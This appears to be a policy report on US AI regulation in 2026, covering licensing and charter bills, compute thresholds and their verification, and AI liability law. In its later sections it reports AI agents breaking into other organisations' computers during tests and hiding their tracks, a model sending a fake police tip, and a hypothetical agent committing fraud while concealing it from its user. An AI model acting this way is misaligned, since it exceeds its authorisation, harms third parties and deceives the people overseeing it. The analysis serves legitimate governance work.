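The bill is meant to catch such systems early, through "precursor characteristics" that, according to Roll Call, include the abilities to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive people, and to modify the system's own functions. A law firm's survey, Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), treats some similar abilities, such as speeding up AI research and entering secured computers without authorization, as part of the definition of superintelligence itself. If one such ability were enough to meet that definition, the permanent ban could apply to products already on sale, because some existing models have already broken into secured systems.

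### A charter for every AI company

Representative Pramila Jayapal proposed on 1 October that every AI company should need a federal charter to do business in the United States (Office of Rep. Pramila Jayapal, *Jayapal Introduces Legislative Framework Establishing National Charter System*, 2026). Her National AI Charter Act would regulate the company first and its models second.

Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) describes a plan under which Congress would have to approve any AI company worth $1 billion or more, and a new National AI Charter Authority would approve smaller ones. Charters would need reapproval every ten years. High-risk systems would have to pass safety tests in isolated government facilities before release, and federal inspectors could order an emergency shutdown. Executives would certify their company's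 compliance every quarter under penalty of perjury.

Many of the other conditions have little to do with dangerous training runs. A company could own AI infrastructure or AI systems but not both, and it could not take part in search or social media. Its board would need a union representative and a public-interest advocate as well as a safety specialist. It would have to pay for copyrighted works and could not make employees train systems designed to replace them. Common Dreams' *Under Jayapal Bill, Every AI Company Would Need a Public Charter* reports that the government could also revoke a company's charter for especially harmful conduct.

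A charter this broad could address risks that no rule about a single run would cover, such as poor security or executives who ignore their safety staff. But it would make the government's strongest penalty hard to use well. Officials who thought one model dangerous might not want to close a company that millions of customers depended on. A company could also lose its charter, or fail to get one from Congress, because of a dispute about wages or market power, even if its models were safe. The framework also doesn't define "AI company", so it is unclear whether a bank that adapts a model for its own customers would need a charter.

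### Where the proposals stood in December 2026

Neither proposal had become law. In late November, Jayapal's was still a framework and had not yet been introduced as a bill. The Ban Superintelligence Act had been introduced in both chambers, but if it doesn't pass before the 119th Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

When the bill appeared, an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), said it was unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the November elections gave Democrats majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Wilkins reports that the bill was gaining support but that moderate Democrats had not yet committed to it.

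A 2026 executive order by President Trump rules out mandatory permits or preclearance for developing or distributing AI models, according to the National Law Review's *Tug of War* (2026). If he vetoed a licensing law, an override would need two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone voted. Counting only the seats that Lau and colleagues report, the Democrats would be 31 representatives and 11 senators short. A licensing law therefore needs either substantial Republican support or a different president.

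### Who can see a training run?

Prosecutors could charge a company over an unlicensed training run without showing that the model hurt anyone, but they would first have to discover the run. Glaeser and Shleifer's case for limits relied on violations that anybody could see, such as a shop open on Sunday, whereas a passer-by can't count the operations inside a data centre.

Outsiders can detect much of the equipment. Satellite images show large buildings, cooling systems and electrical substations. Utilities know how much power a site draws, and chip makers know how many chips they sold and to whom. A site with 100,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second and working at 40 per cent of capacity, could perform 10²⁵ operations in about three days and roughly 1.3 × 10²⁷ in a year. With cooling and other equipment, it might draw about 150 megawatts, enough for a small city, so it would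 be hard to hide.

That annual figure is an upper limit on the computation the owner could have used for one model. The owner can also use the same chips to answer customers' questions, run experiments or train several smaller models, and the building looks much the same in each case. If an observer knows only that the largest run took between 10 and 90 per cent of the year's work, the observer can conclude only that it used between 1.3 × 10²⁶ and 1.1 × 10²⁷ operations. Even during a complete pause on advanced training, a busy data centre would not prove that its owner was breaking the rules.

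Developers sometimes publish how much computation a training run used. Meta reported that its open model Llama 3.1 had 405 billion parameters and trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Six operations per parameter per token gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, which matches Meta's published total. For closed models, which developers keep on their own computers, outsiders usually know neither the parameter count nor the token count. OpenAI declined to disclose GPT-4's training compute in 2023, and other developers of closed models have mostly been as secretive. The research group Epoch AI estimates compute from hardware, budgets and test results, but its estimates can easily be several times too high or too low. They are accurate enough for studying trends, but a prosecutor couldn't use them to prove that a run exceeded a limit by 20 per cent.

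A government has better sources than satellite images, because it can demand chip records, electricity bills and engineering logs, and question employees under oath. Large runs also need many engineers, any of whom could report a violation. Representative Ro Khanna has proposed placing independent auditors inside every frontier laboratory, according to Common Dreams' *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI*, and the Ban Superintelligence Act would provide access to data centres for the same purpose. With such powers, the cost of finding an illegal run by a known developer is probably small compared with the value of the run, though still well above zero. As with the pesticide factory's batches, inspectors would have to do the same counting for a cap as for a tax. Ease of enforcement is therefore a reason to prefer a compute cap only over liability,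 and only when harm would be hard to trace.

### Checking what the chips did

Technical verification would help when companies falsify their records or foreign governments won't let inspectors question their engineers. Shavit (2023) proposed in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* that chips should occasionally save a record of the model they are training. The developer would keep a full account of each declared run. Inspectors would examine a sample of chips, check that their records matched a declared run, and repeat small parts of the training to confirm that the account was true.

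Inspectors could check a random sample of chips rather than all of them, because an illegal run needs many chips. If a company secretly used 2,000 of its 100,000 chips, an inspector who checked 150 at random would have about a 95 per cent chance of picking at least one of the 2,000. But this works only if inspectors know where all the chips are, because sampling the chips in a declared building can't find those kept in an undeclared one.

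In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp, Marks and colleagues (2025) described six largely separate ways to check large-scale AI work, including security features in the chips, monitoring devices attached to them, and programmes for whistle-blowers. They concluded that governments could eventually combine these to verify compliance, but that many of the technologies had not been built or tested against determined cheats. Verifying an international agreement is harder than enforcing a domestic licence, because the inspected country would be a rival that wanted to protect its secrets. A US department could start with audits and sworn testimony, and add technical checks as they became reliable.

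A developer could also try to get around the definition of a run. It might train a model with 9 × 10²⁴ operations, stop, and continue later under another name. The law can deal with this by counting all the operations that went into a model. But a developer could instead start from an open model that somebody else had trained, or use a large model's answers to train a smaller one. It is less clear whether it should then have to count the operations used to train the open model or produce the answers. If these are left out, a run under the threshold may produce a model that took much more compute in total, but counting them may require figures that nobody will give the developer.

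### A threshold that gets out of date

A fixed threshold also becomes outdated as methods improve, because better designs and training data let developers reach the same capability with less compute each year. Suppose training a model takes 10²⁶ operations today, and officials decide that models this capable need a licence. The table shows how many operations an equally capable model would take in later years, depending on how fast that number falls.

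| Years later | If compute needed falls threefold a year | If it falls sixfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.7 × 10²⁵ |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 × 10²⁴ |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 × 10²³ |

A developer could escape a threshold of 10²⁶ almost immediately by waiting for a small improvement. A threshold of 10²⁵ would cover the same capability for about two years at the slower rate, but only about 15 months at the faster one.

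Nobody knows precisely how fast the compute needed for a given performance is falling. Ho, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) compared language models from 2012 to 2023 in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* and estimated that it halved about every eight months, a 2.8-fold fall each year. Their 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 5 to 14 months, or between 5.3-fold and 1.8-fold a year. After two years, matching a model trained with 10²⁶ operations might therefore take between 3.6 × 10²⁴ and 3 × 10²⁵. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025) that the rate had reached about fourfold a year.

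Averages like these may also mislead a regulator. Gundlach, Fogelson, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* that much of the past gain came from a few changes that help large models far more than small ones. If so, the compute needed for a small model may fall much more slowly than the average. The estimates also measure how well models predict text, and the compute needed for other abilities, such as helping someone make a weapon, could fall faster or slower.

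Meanwhile, the largest runs keep growing, so a threshold that only a few companies could reach when lawmakers wrote it soon covers ordinary products. Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations by mid-2025, over a year before Sanders and Casar used that number to define advanced AI. A fixed threshold can therefore cover routine work by companies well behind the frontier while missing a smaller run that reproduces a capability officials once thought dangerous.

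Congress could let officials change the threshold, as the Ban Superintelligence Act would. Raising it would exempt routine work but would also exempt more models with the dangerous capabilities it was meant to catch. Lowering it would make violations harder to find. At 10²⁵ operations, a developer with 2,000 of the chips described earlier needs about five months and perhaps 3 megawatts of power, which wouldn't stand out among ordinary data centres. At 2.8 × 10²⁴, the same chips need only 40 days. As a particular capability came to need less computation, officials could keep lowering the threshold to cover it only while the training runs were still large enough to detect.

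S. 2938 and the Ban Superintelligence Act also differ in who can change the threshold. If Congress must approve every change, the threshold may be years out of date. If the department can change it alone, a company may plan a legal run and find before the run is finished that it needs a charter. Applying new thresholds only to runs that start at least six months after the change would reduce this problem, but developers could rush to start runs within those six months.

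All this weakens the comparison with Weitzman's sharp threshold, where a cap is valuable because a little more of the activity causes disaster. Nobody has found an amount of compute at which models suddenly become dangerous, and if there is one, better methods keep moving it. Heim and Koessler (2024) argue in *Training Compute Thresholds* that compute is best used as a first filter to decide which models deserve closer examination. On this view, officials would then use other evidence to decide what to do about those models. A rough measure is much better suited to this use, because flagging a harmless run leads to an unnecessary inspection instead of an unnecessary ban.

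### Improvements after the main run

After pretraining, the main run on a huge body of text, developers improve a model in other ways, such as rewarding it for correct answers, teaching it to use tools, or letting it work longer on each question. Davidson, Denain, Villalobos and colleagues (2023) compared such methods in *AI Capabilities Can Be Significantly Improved without Expensive Retraining*. Most of the methods they studied improved performance on the relevant tests by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and some by more than a twentyfold increase would have. The methods usually cost less than 1 per cent as much as the original training.

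A model trained with 9 × 10²⁴ operations would fall just outside the definition of advanced AI. If later improvements were worth a fivefold increase in training compute, it could perform some tasks as well as a model trained with 4.5 × 10²⁵ operations, but its official count of training operations would barely change. The gains vary by task, so it wouldn't match that model at everything.

The model trained with the most compute may also no longer be the most capable. Epoch AI estimated in *Why GPT-5 Used Less Training Compute Than GPT-4.5* (2025) that OpenAI used less compute on GPT-5, the later and stronger model, because it put more effort into the stages after pretraining. A licensing threshold set between the two models' compute totals would have covered GPT-4.5 but missed GPT-5.

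Lawmakers can require developers to count compute from every stage of training, including reward-based training, which now uses a lot of compute. This wouldn't cover the extra computation a customer pays for when a model spends an hour on a problem, or software that lets hundreds of copies work together. These uses happen after the run ends, so a licence for the run can control them only through conditions that last as long as the model does.

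### Regulating companies instead of models

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argue that the law should regulate the few companies that develop the most powerful AI, rather than start from models. Lawmakers could identify these companies by, for instance, their annual spending on AI research and development. The rules would cover a company's work as a whole, including its security and its use of unreleased models, so the company couldn't escape them by splitting a training run or moving compute to a later stage.

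Spending is also easier to check than operations. Large companies already record it for investors and tax authorities, and an auditor doesn't need to understand how the model works to find that a few per cent is missing. A spending threshold would also become outdated, since a fixed budget buys more capability every year, but a company at the frontier has to keep spending heavily to stay there.

Ball and Ramakrishnan's argument is about whom to regulate, and it doesn't imply that those companies need a licence. The law could instead require the companies to publish safety plans and let inspectors check whether they follow the plans. The National Law Review describes a draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act that works this way. It would require frontier developers with revenue above $500 million to publish how they assess risks, submit to independent audits, and report serious safety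 incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours for the most urgent. Jayapal's charter also regulates companies, but it requires them to get permission in advance.

A revenue threshold would miss a company that has not yet sold anything, however large its funding. Investors valued Safe Superintelligence, which was founded to build AI more capable than people, at $32 billion in 2025, before it had released a product. A threshold based on spending or market value could catch such a company. Any of these thresholds would exempt small firms. If a small firm could build a dangerous model cheaply, only liability would restrain it, and liability works worst for small firms because they are the least able to pay damages. Lawmakers could cover any company that passed either a spending threshold or a compute threshold, but they would then need to keep both up to date.

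### Harm that nobody can undo

Supporters of licensing argue above all that some harm can't be reversed or compensated. Sanders told reporters that AI could cause a catastrophe on the scale of the Chernobyl nuclear disaster or a global pandemic. A developer can't recall a model once strangers have copied it, so a mistake in one run may remain dangerous for years. But if officials refuse a run and later change their minds, the developer can usually still carry it out. The delay does harm too, which could include deaths that a new medicine would have prevented.

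Opponents reply that officials don't know enough to choose well. House Speaker Mike Johnson has said that Congress is "obviously less qualified" than the people building the technology to understand it. This is a good objection to the part of Jayapal's framework that would have Congress itself approve large companies, but it applies less to a specialist department with access to the developers' own tests. Sanders, by contrast, thinks it reckless to let companies continue when they don't know where the technology will go next. If developers can't predict what a run will produce, they are also poor judges of whether to go ahead, and unlike a regulator they would profit from doing so.

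How much officials need to know depends on how bad the worst runs would be. Suppose companies apply for 1,000 runs, of which 10 would each do net harm H and the other 990 would each bring net benefits V. Officials refuse eight of the ten dangerous runs but also refuse 99 safe ones by mistake. The licence prevents 8H and loses 99V, so it beats having no rule if H is more than about 12 times V. A complete ban would prevent another 2H but lose another 891V, so it would beat the licence only if H were more than about 446 times V.

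If the officials had no skill and refused a tenth of all runs at random, they would stop one dangerous run and 99 safe ones. The licence would then be worth having only if H were more than 99 times V, in which case a complete ban would be better still. So the knowledge objection is strongest against a licence for moderate dangers. If the dangers are extreme, and a few of the thousand runs really do carry them, the officials' lack of skill is a reason to ban all the runs rather than allow them all. Critics of licensing often dispute that there are any such runs, and counting past disasters can't settle the question.

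Licensing could also protect the companies already ahead. An application that cost $50 million to prepare would add 1 per cent to the cost of a $5 billion project but 50 per cent to that of a $100 million one. A pause could be worth even more to the leaders. If they could keep selling their existing models while nobody was allowed to train a better one, they would resemble the factories in Buchanan and Tullock's theory, which profit from a limit on new entrants. Jayapal's rules against owning both models and infrastructure are partly meant to prevent this, and lawmakers could also charge fees that rise with the size of the run. But officials would still depend on the largest developers for much of their information, and probably for many of their recruits.

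A US licensing requirement could also stop only runs within reach of US law. Casar acknowledged that some people, including in the industry, oppose a compulsory domestic pause without an international agreement. The bill would direct the government to seek such an agreement and to use export controls in the meantime. If foreign developers carried on and soon reached the same capabilities, refusing a run would delay the risk rather than prevent it, and the refused company might have been more careful than they were. The benefit of refusing a run therefore depends partly on how long foreign developers would take to match it.

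## Could courts trace and prove harm done by frontier AI?

The Trump administration hopes that lawsuits can make new AI rules unnecessary. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, think existing liability law would work better than new rules. Liability law can work better only if victims can find out whose system hurt them and then prove their case.

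Most lawsuits over harm done by frontier AI would fall under tort law, which lets people sue those who have wrongfully injured them. Each US state has its own tort law, but the requirements for a negligence claim are much the same in all of them. The plaintiff must show that the developer owed her a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused her injury, that the injury was foreseeable, and that the law compensates injuries of that kind. Courts have hardly begun to apply these tests to AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own by using other software.

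### From duty to damage

Suppose a criminal uses a company's AI agent to shut down a hospital's computers. A patient dies, the hospital spends $5 million on repairs, and the police never find the criminal. The hospital and the patient's family sue the developer.

Courts would probably have little trouble finding a duty of care. Van der Merwe and colleagues explain that a developer owes reasonable care to anyone whose person or property its work foreseeably endangers, even people who have never used its products. Courts are less willing to compensate purely financial losses, so a caterer who lost business while the hospital was closed would probably recover nothing.

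Breach means a failure to take reasonable care. A court would consider safety laws, expert opinion and the practice of other developers, so the hospital might show that the company skipped a test for hacking ability that its rivals ran. The company holds the evidence for this. American courts let plaintiffs demand internal documents, but usually only after a judge has refused to dismiss the case, so plaintiffs must first say what the company did wrong. The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns for stricter control of AI, calls the burden on victims impossible because they "can't prove what they can't see". That is too strong for cases in which plaintiffs obtain the documents.

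To prove causation, the hospital must show that the missing precaution would have prevented the attack. The company could reply that the criminal would have evaded the safeguard or used a rival's agent instead. If one company trained the model, another adapted it and a third sold it to the criminal, it may also be unclear which to blame. Van der Merwe and colleagues add that someone whose bank login is stolen may never learn that the thief used AI.

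Courts may treat a criminal's misuse of an AI system as an intervening cause, which frees the developer from liability if it could not have foreseen the misuse. Developers have warned for years that criminals might misuse their systems, so they would find it hard to argue that they could not have foreseen it. But some courts have protected gun manufacturers from liability even for foreseeable misuse, and van der Merwe and colleagues expect states to differ about AI in the same way.

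Lawsuits over a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University may provide an early test. Survivors and victims' families have sued OpenAI, which asked a federal court to dismiss three of the suits, arguing that a chatbot isn't liable when someone uses factual information to commit a crime (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). The plaintiffs amended their claims, and in late November OpenAI asked the court to dismiss those too (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*). Congress could also decide the question for every state. The Fulcrum describes a 2026 proposal under which developers would not be responsible for third parties' misuse of their tools, so the hospital could sue only the criminal, whom nobody can find.

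However, a manufacturer can still be liable when a user was careless. In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found Tesla one-third responsible for a fatal crash involving its Autopilot system, even though the driver had taken his eyes off the road to reach for his phone.

The last element, damage, should be easy to prove in the hospital's case, because the law compensates for both the death and the repairs. It is much harder to prove when an AI system harms a whole society without injuring any particular person.

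### Defective products and dangerous activities

In a product liability claim, the plaintiff tries to show that the product was defective. Many states require her to prove that the manufacturer could have used a safer design at reasonable cost, which is similar to proving that it failed to take a precaution. In some states, including California, she can instead show that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect.

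In a product liability claim, a court must first accept that an AI system is a product. American courts have usually said that software isn't one unless it is part of a physical object, but this may be changing. In *Garcia v. Character.AI*, a mother sued over a chatbot that she said had contributed to her son's suicide. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* notes that the court let her product liability claim proceed in May 2025 because the claim concerned the app's design rather than the ideas the app expressed. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the design was defective. Van der Merwe and colleagues had warned that tort law develops slowly because most viable claims settle before judgment.

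OpenAI still argues in the Florida State case that ChatGPT isn't a product. A bill pending in New Jersey would classify chatbots as products subject to strict liability, according to Legal 500's *New Jersey Bill Would Treat AI Chatbots As Products* (2026).

Courts also impose strict liability for a few abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting or keeping a tiger. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston and one of the main academic advocates of AI liability, argues that courts should add the creation of powerful AI systems that nobody fully understands. When deciding whether an activity qualifies, courts consider how large the risk is, how far reasonable care can reduce it, how common the activity is and how much society gains from it. Weil's case is helped by the fact that only a few companies train frontier models and careful ones can't remove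 all the danger. The models' value to society counts against it, as does courts' reluctance to add new activities.

Courts also usually refuse to apply this rule to dangerous objects once the manufacturer has sold them. The rule therefore suits laboratory accidents better than harm done by a released model. Product liability is better suited to released models, since a company has not sold a model it is still testing.

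| Claim | Harm during training or testing | Harm after release | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Available | Available | Naming a precaution the developer should have taken |
| Product liability | Probably unavailable | Available if the system is a product | Proving a safer design, in many states |
| Strict liability for an abnormally dangerous activity | Possible | Unlikely | Persuading a court to add AI to the list |

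### The missing precaution

Someone who sues an AI developer for negligence has to name something it should have done. Courts seldom ask whether the developer should have built the system at all, just as they seldom ask whether a careful driver's trip was worth the risk. In *The Case for AI Liability*, Weil (2025) expects courts to ask only narrow questions about AI, such as whether the company used established safety methods. If OpenAI runs all the standard tests before releasing a model, and a criminal then gets around the model's safeguards to run a huge scam, the company probably won't be liable, even if its engineers knew the safeguards were weak.

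This is the activity-level problem Shavell identified, but it matters more for AI than for driving because nobody yet knows how to make the most powerful systems reliably safe. Suppose a developer has taken every known precaution. Waiting a year for better ones would cost it $300 million in profit but spare other people $400 million in expected harm, so it should wait. Under a negligence rule it will release the model now, because it has already done everything a court would require. Under strict liability it would wait if it expected to pay for the harm in full.

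In May 2025, a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in one of the first American defamation suits over a chatbot. ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that Mark Walters, a radio host, had been accused of embezzlement. Walters argued that a careful company would not release a system that makes up such things. The judge held that this was not enough to prove negligence, because Walters had not shown what OpenAI should have done differently to prevent the error. She also ruled against him on other grounds, including that the journalist soon found out the story was false, so the case would probably have failed even if he had proved negligence.

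Courts can demand more than an industry's usual practice. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held the owners of two tugboats liable for sending them to sea without working radios, which would have warned them of a storm, although most tug owners didn't supply radios either. A court could likewise decide that every AI developer tests too little. But radios were cheap and already on sale, whereas people harmed by an AI system may be unable to point to a similar precaution if no developer knows how to prevent the behaviour that harmed them.

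Plaintiffs can sometimes use a developer's own documents to show what precaution it could have taken. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* describes a suit by the parents of Bowen Wan, who died after allegedly following a 25-day plan from ChatGPT to stop taking her seizure medicine. OpenAI's public rulebook for its models sets a firm limit, which users can't override, on reproducing copyrighted text, but gives less weight to its guidance on medical advice. The parents argue that OpenAI knew how to build a firm limit and should have built one for prescriptions. They have not yet proved any of this. If the argument succeeds, it will help people whose injuries a simple rule could have prevented, but it will also give developers a reason to publish less about how they control their models.

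Some draft laws would let courts consider the whole design. Senator Marsha Blackburn's Trump America AI Act would not require plaintiffs to prove that a safer design existed if the actual one was "manifestly unreasonable", according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability* (2026). The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, has a similar provision, as Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* explains. A court applying these provisions would come close to asking whether the company should have built the system. But it would probably find a design manifestly unreasonable only if the product had little value, and frontier models have many valuable uses.

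### Rhode Island's SB 358

Weil helped design Rhode Island's Senate Bill 358, which would remove the need to name a precaution in some cases. The plaintiff would have to prove that the AI system's conduct would be a tort if a human had done it, and that neither the user nor any intermediary that modified the system intended the conduct or could reasonably have foreseen it. The developer would then be liable, however careful it had been.

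Weil gives the example of a user who tells an agent to start a profitable internet business. The agent decides that the easiest way is to send fraudulent emails and steal people's identities, and it hides this from the user. Existing Rhode Island law requires the victims to prove that the developer omitted a specific precaution that would have protected them, but such a precaution may not have existed. SB 358 would make the developer pay because the user is innocent and a human who did the same would be liable.

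The arrangement resembles the long-standing rule that an employer pays for wrongs its employees commit in the course of their work, even if it hired and supervised them carefully. But some torts, such as fraud, depend on what the wrongdoer knew or intended, and many people doubt that AI systems know or intend anything. The bill would let the court presume that a system had the state of mind the court would infer from the same behaviour in a human, and the developer could try to rebut this.

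Kevin Frazier, a law fellow at the University of Texas, objects to state liability rules of this sort. He thinks that rules that differ between states would slow innovation and disadvantage small developers. He also thinks that norms for AI are still too unsettled for tort law, and that judges and state governments don't know enough to apply such rules consistently. Weil replies that strict liability doesn't tell developers how to build anything, so they would not have to follow different instructions in each state. He adds that if AI is as valuable as Frazier believes, companies will still want to develop it even if they have to pay for the harm it does.

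Weil is more convincing on the question of expertise. Under SB 358, a judge would only have to decide whether a human who behaved like the agent would be liable, which judges do every day, and not whether the company's training methods were good enough. His reply about differing rules is less complete. The damages a developer could expect to pay would still vary with each state's rules on damages and on what counts as a tort, and the developer couldn't easily keep a widely used model out of the states where they would be highest.

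The condition about users could cause more trouble. As stories of misbehaving agents spread, a developer can argue that any user could have foreseen what happened. Contracts may support that argument. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) reports that one of the largest AI providers has told business customers in its terms that they are "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. Such a contract doesn't bind a stranger whose identity the agent stole, but it warns the customer that mistakes happen. If a court then blamed the customer, the victim would have to recover from a small business that might have few assets. SB 358 also wouldn't help the hospital in the earlier example, because the criminal intended the attack.

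The Rhode Island legislature ended its 2025 session without passing SB 358. In October 2026, Weil was still warning that an AI agent might do something a person would be prosecuted for, with nobody legally responsible (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*).

Two proposals from members of Congress differ on whether plaintiffs must identify a precaution that the developer failed to take. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft called the CLAIM Act on 7 October 2026. It would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*), and Stanciuc reports that developers would be responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. Plaintiffs would therefore not need to identify a missing precaution. They would still need to under the AI Agent Accountability Act, from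 Senators Hawley and Chris Murphy. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, it would make developers civilly and criminally liable if they knew or had reason to know that an agent could hack and failed to install reasonable safeguards.

Unlike the senators' bill, Trahan's draft would give developers a reason to delay a release that no known safeguard could make safe. After the November elections, Democrats were preparing bills on company liability and independent testing, according to EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026).

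### Who traced the break-ins of 2026?

None of these reforms helps a victim who doesn't know whom to sue. In several incidents in 2026, AI agents broke into other organisations' computers without anyone telling them to. These incidents give some evidence about how hard it is to find out who was responsible.

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face detected the attack and disclosed it on 16 July, but it was OpenAI that identified its agents as the probable source. OpenAI reached that conclusion on 20 July, according to its technical report, and told the public later that month. According to The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face*, reports by the research organisations METR and Redwood Research found that about 700 agents took part and that they tried to hide what they had done.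 Hugging Face might have traced them eventually, but it would have had to do so without OpenAI's logs.

Anthropic's incidents took longer to come out. On 30 July, the company disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during tests dating back to April, so the earliest incident may have been about three months old. Business Today's *OpenAI faces lawsuit over Hugging Face system breach incident* reports that Anthropic and Google disclosed their cases after OpenAI disclosed its own. The timing suggests that OpenAI's disclosure prompted the others, and that some victims could have waited much longer to find out without it.

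OpenAI's agents also targeted an Australian government website that held health information. Dickinson Wright lists this incident along with attempts against the US Department of Commerce and the Securities and Exchange Commission. An agency that finds strange traffic on its website has little reason to suspect an AI company running a test before it suspects foreign spies or ordinary criminals.

Outsiders can sometimes trace an attack without a confession from the developer. Independent researchers connected a May 2026 attack on RubyGems, a software registry, to OpenAI's agents through clues such as names containing "oai" and code that looked machine-written. OpenAI said it was investigating. But such clues might not satisfy a court, and a more careful agent would not leave them.

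Many harms would be harder to trace than these. In the Hugging Face and Anthropic cases, the developer ran the agents itself, so it had records of what they did. If a criminal downloads an open model and runs it on his own machines, the developer has no records to check. The harm may also look like something people do all the time. Stanciuc mentions that Anthropic's models sent a fake tip to the police during testing, and a police officer who receives a false tip has little reason to suspect an AI system. The known incidents are only those that somebody traced, so they probably make tracing look easier than it is.

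### A lawsuit without the main victim

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 29 September, after the break-in at Hugging Face. Hugging Face had not joined the suit. LASST asked for an order forbidding OpenAI's agents to enter other people's computers without permission and requiring the company to change its development practices. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit".

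LASST didn't have to trace the attack, because OpenAI had admitted that its agents were responsible. Business Today reports that LASST also named missing precautions, alleging that OpenAI had switched off safeguards against hacking during the test and then failed to supervise the agents carefully. The case is easier than most in this respect, since a court could find the precautions inadequate without deciding whether OpenAI should have trained the models.

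Knowledge and damage are harder to prove. California's computer crime law applies to someone who "knowingly" enters a computer without permission or causes it to happen, and OpenAI can say that it never told its agents to attack anyone. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) explains that LASST relies partly on another California law, in force since January 2026, which bars defendants from escaping liability by arguing that their AI acted autonomously. But removing that defence doesn't prove that OpenAI knew. Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* reports that LASST also alleges that the company knew its agents were running amok. Humanoid Liability, a website that tracks such laws, notes that developers can still argue that they took ordinary care, that the harm was unforeseeable, or that the AI didn't cause it.

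LASST also has to show that the incident harmed LASST itself. It says it had to divert staff and money from its normal work to educate regulators and the public about the attack, and it uses this as its basis for suing under California's unfair competition law. California's highest court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023, so the claim isn't hopeless. But LASST's costs are much smaller and less direct than those of the company whose systems OpenAI's agents entered. If the main victims prefer to settle privately or cooperate with a developer they depend on, courts may decide few cases about even the clearest harms.

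### Harm that belongs to nobody in particular

Some harm has no individual victim who can sue. Suppose a developer's system writes a million misleading messages before an election and changes the result. No voter could show that the messages injured them or damaged their property, and few could show that any particular message changed anyone's vote. Weil accepts that nobody could bring a tort suit over election interference or the spread of misinformation, although he doubts that AI will do much harm this way. Van der Merwe and colleagues think regulation is better suited to such cases.

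Competition between developers can also cause harm that no court could trace. Weil's example is Meta's release of its open model Llama 3.1, which plausibly helped other companies catch up with the leaders. If the leaders then rushed out their next models, and one of these injured someone, the victim could sue the company that made it but not Meta. Strict liability would discourage that company from cutting corners, but Meta would still have no financial reason to consider how its release affected its rivals.

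Public officials can sue over some widespread harms that individuals would find too small or too expensive to pursue. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general filed coordinated suits against OpenAI on 14 October, and that many of their claims resembled those Meta had settled in August. An attorney general can sue under a consumer protection law without first gathering thousands of victims, but only if a law forbids what the company did. Releasing a good model isn't unlawful, even if it puts pressure on rivals.

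### Europe makes proof easier

In 2024 the European Union adopted a revised Product Liability Directive, replacing one from 1985. Software, including AI systems, now counts as a product whether a customer installs it or uses it over the internet. A manufacturer can also be liable for a defect that appears after sale if it still controls the software through updates. Member states had until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, and it covers products that companies put on the market after that date.

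Victims don't have to prove negligence, but they must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between the two. Under the directive, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence that it holds if the victim presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible. The court must also presume some facts unless the company disproves them. For instance, it must presume that a product was defective if the company refused to disclose evidence, if the product didn't meet mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use. It must also presume that a defect caused the victim's damage if that kind of defect typically causes that kind of damage.

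A further presumption applies when technical or scientific complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove the defect or the causal link, even after disclosure. The victim then only has to show that the defect or link is likely. This suits AI particularly well, because a patient given a dangerous recommendation by a medical AI would not have to explain what happened inside a model that its own developer doesn't fully understand.

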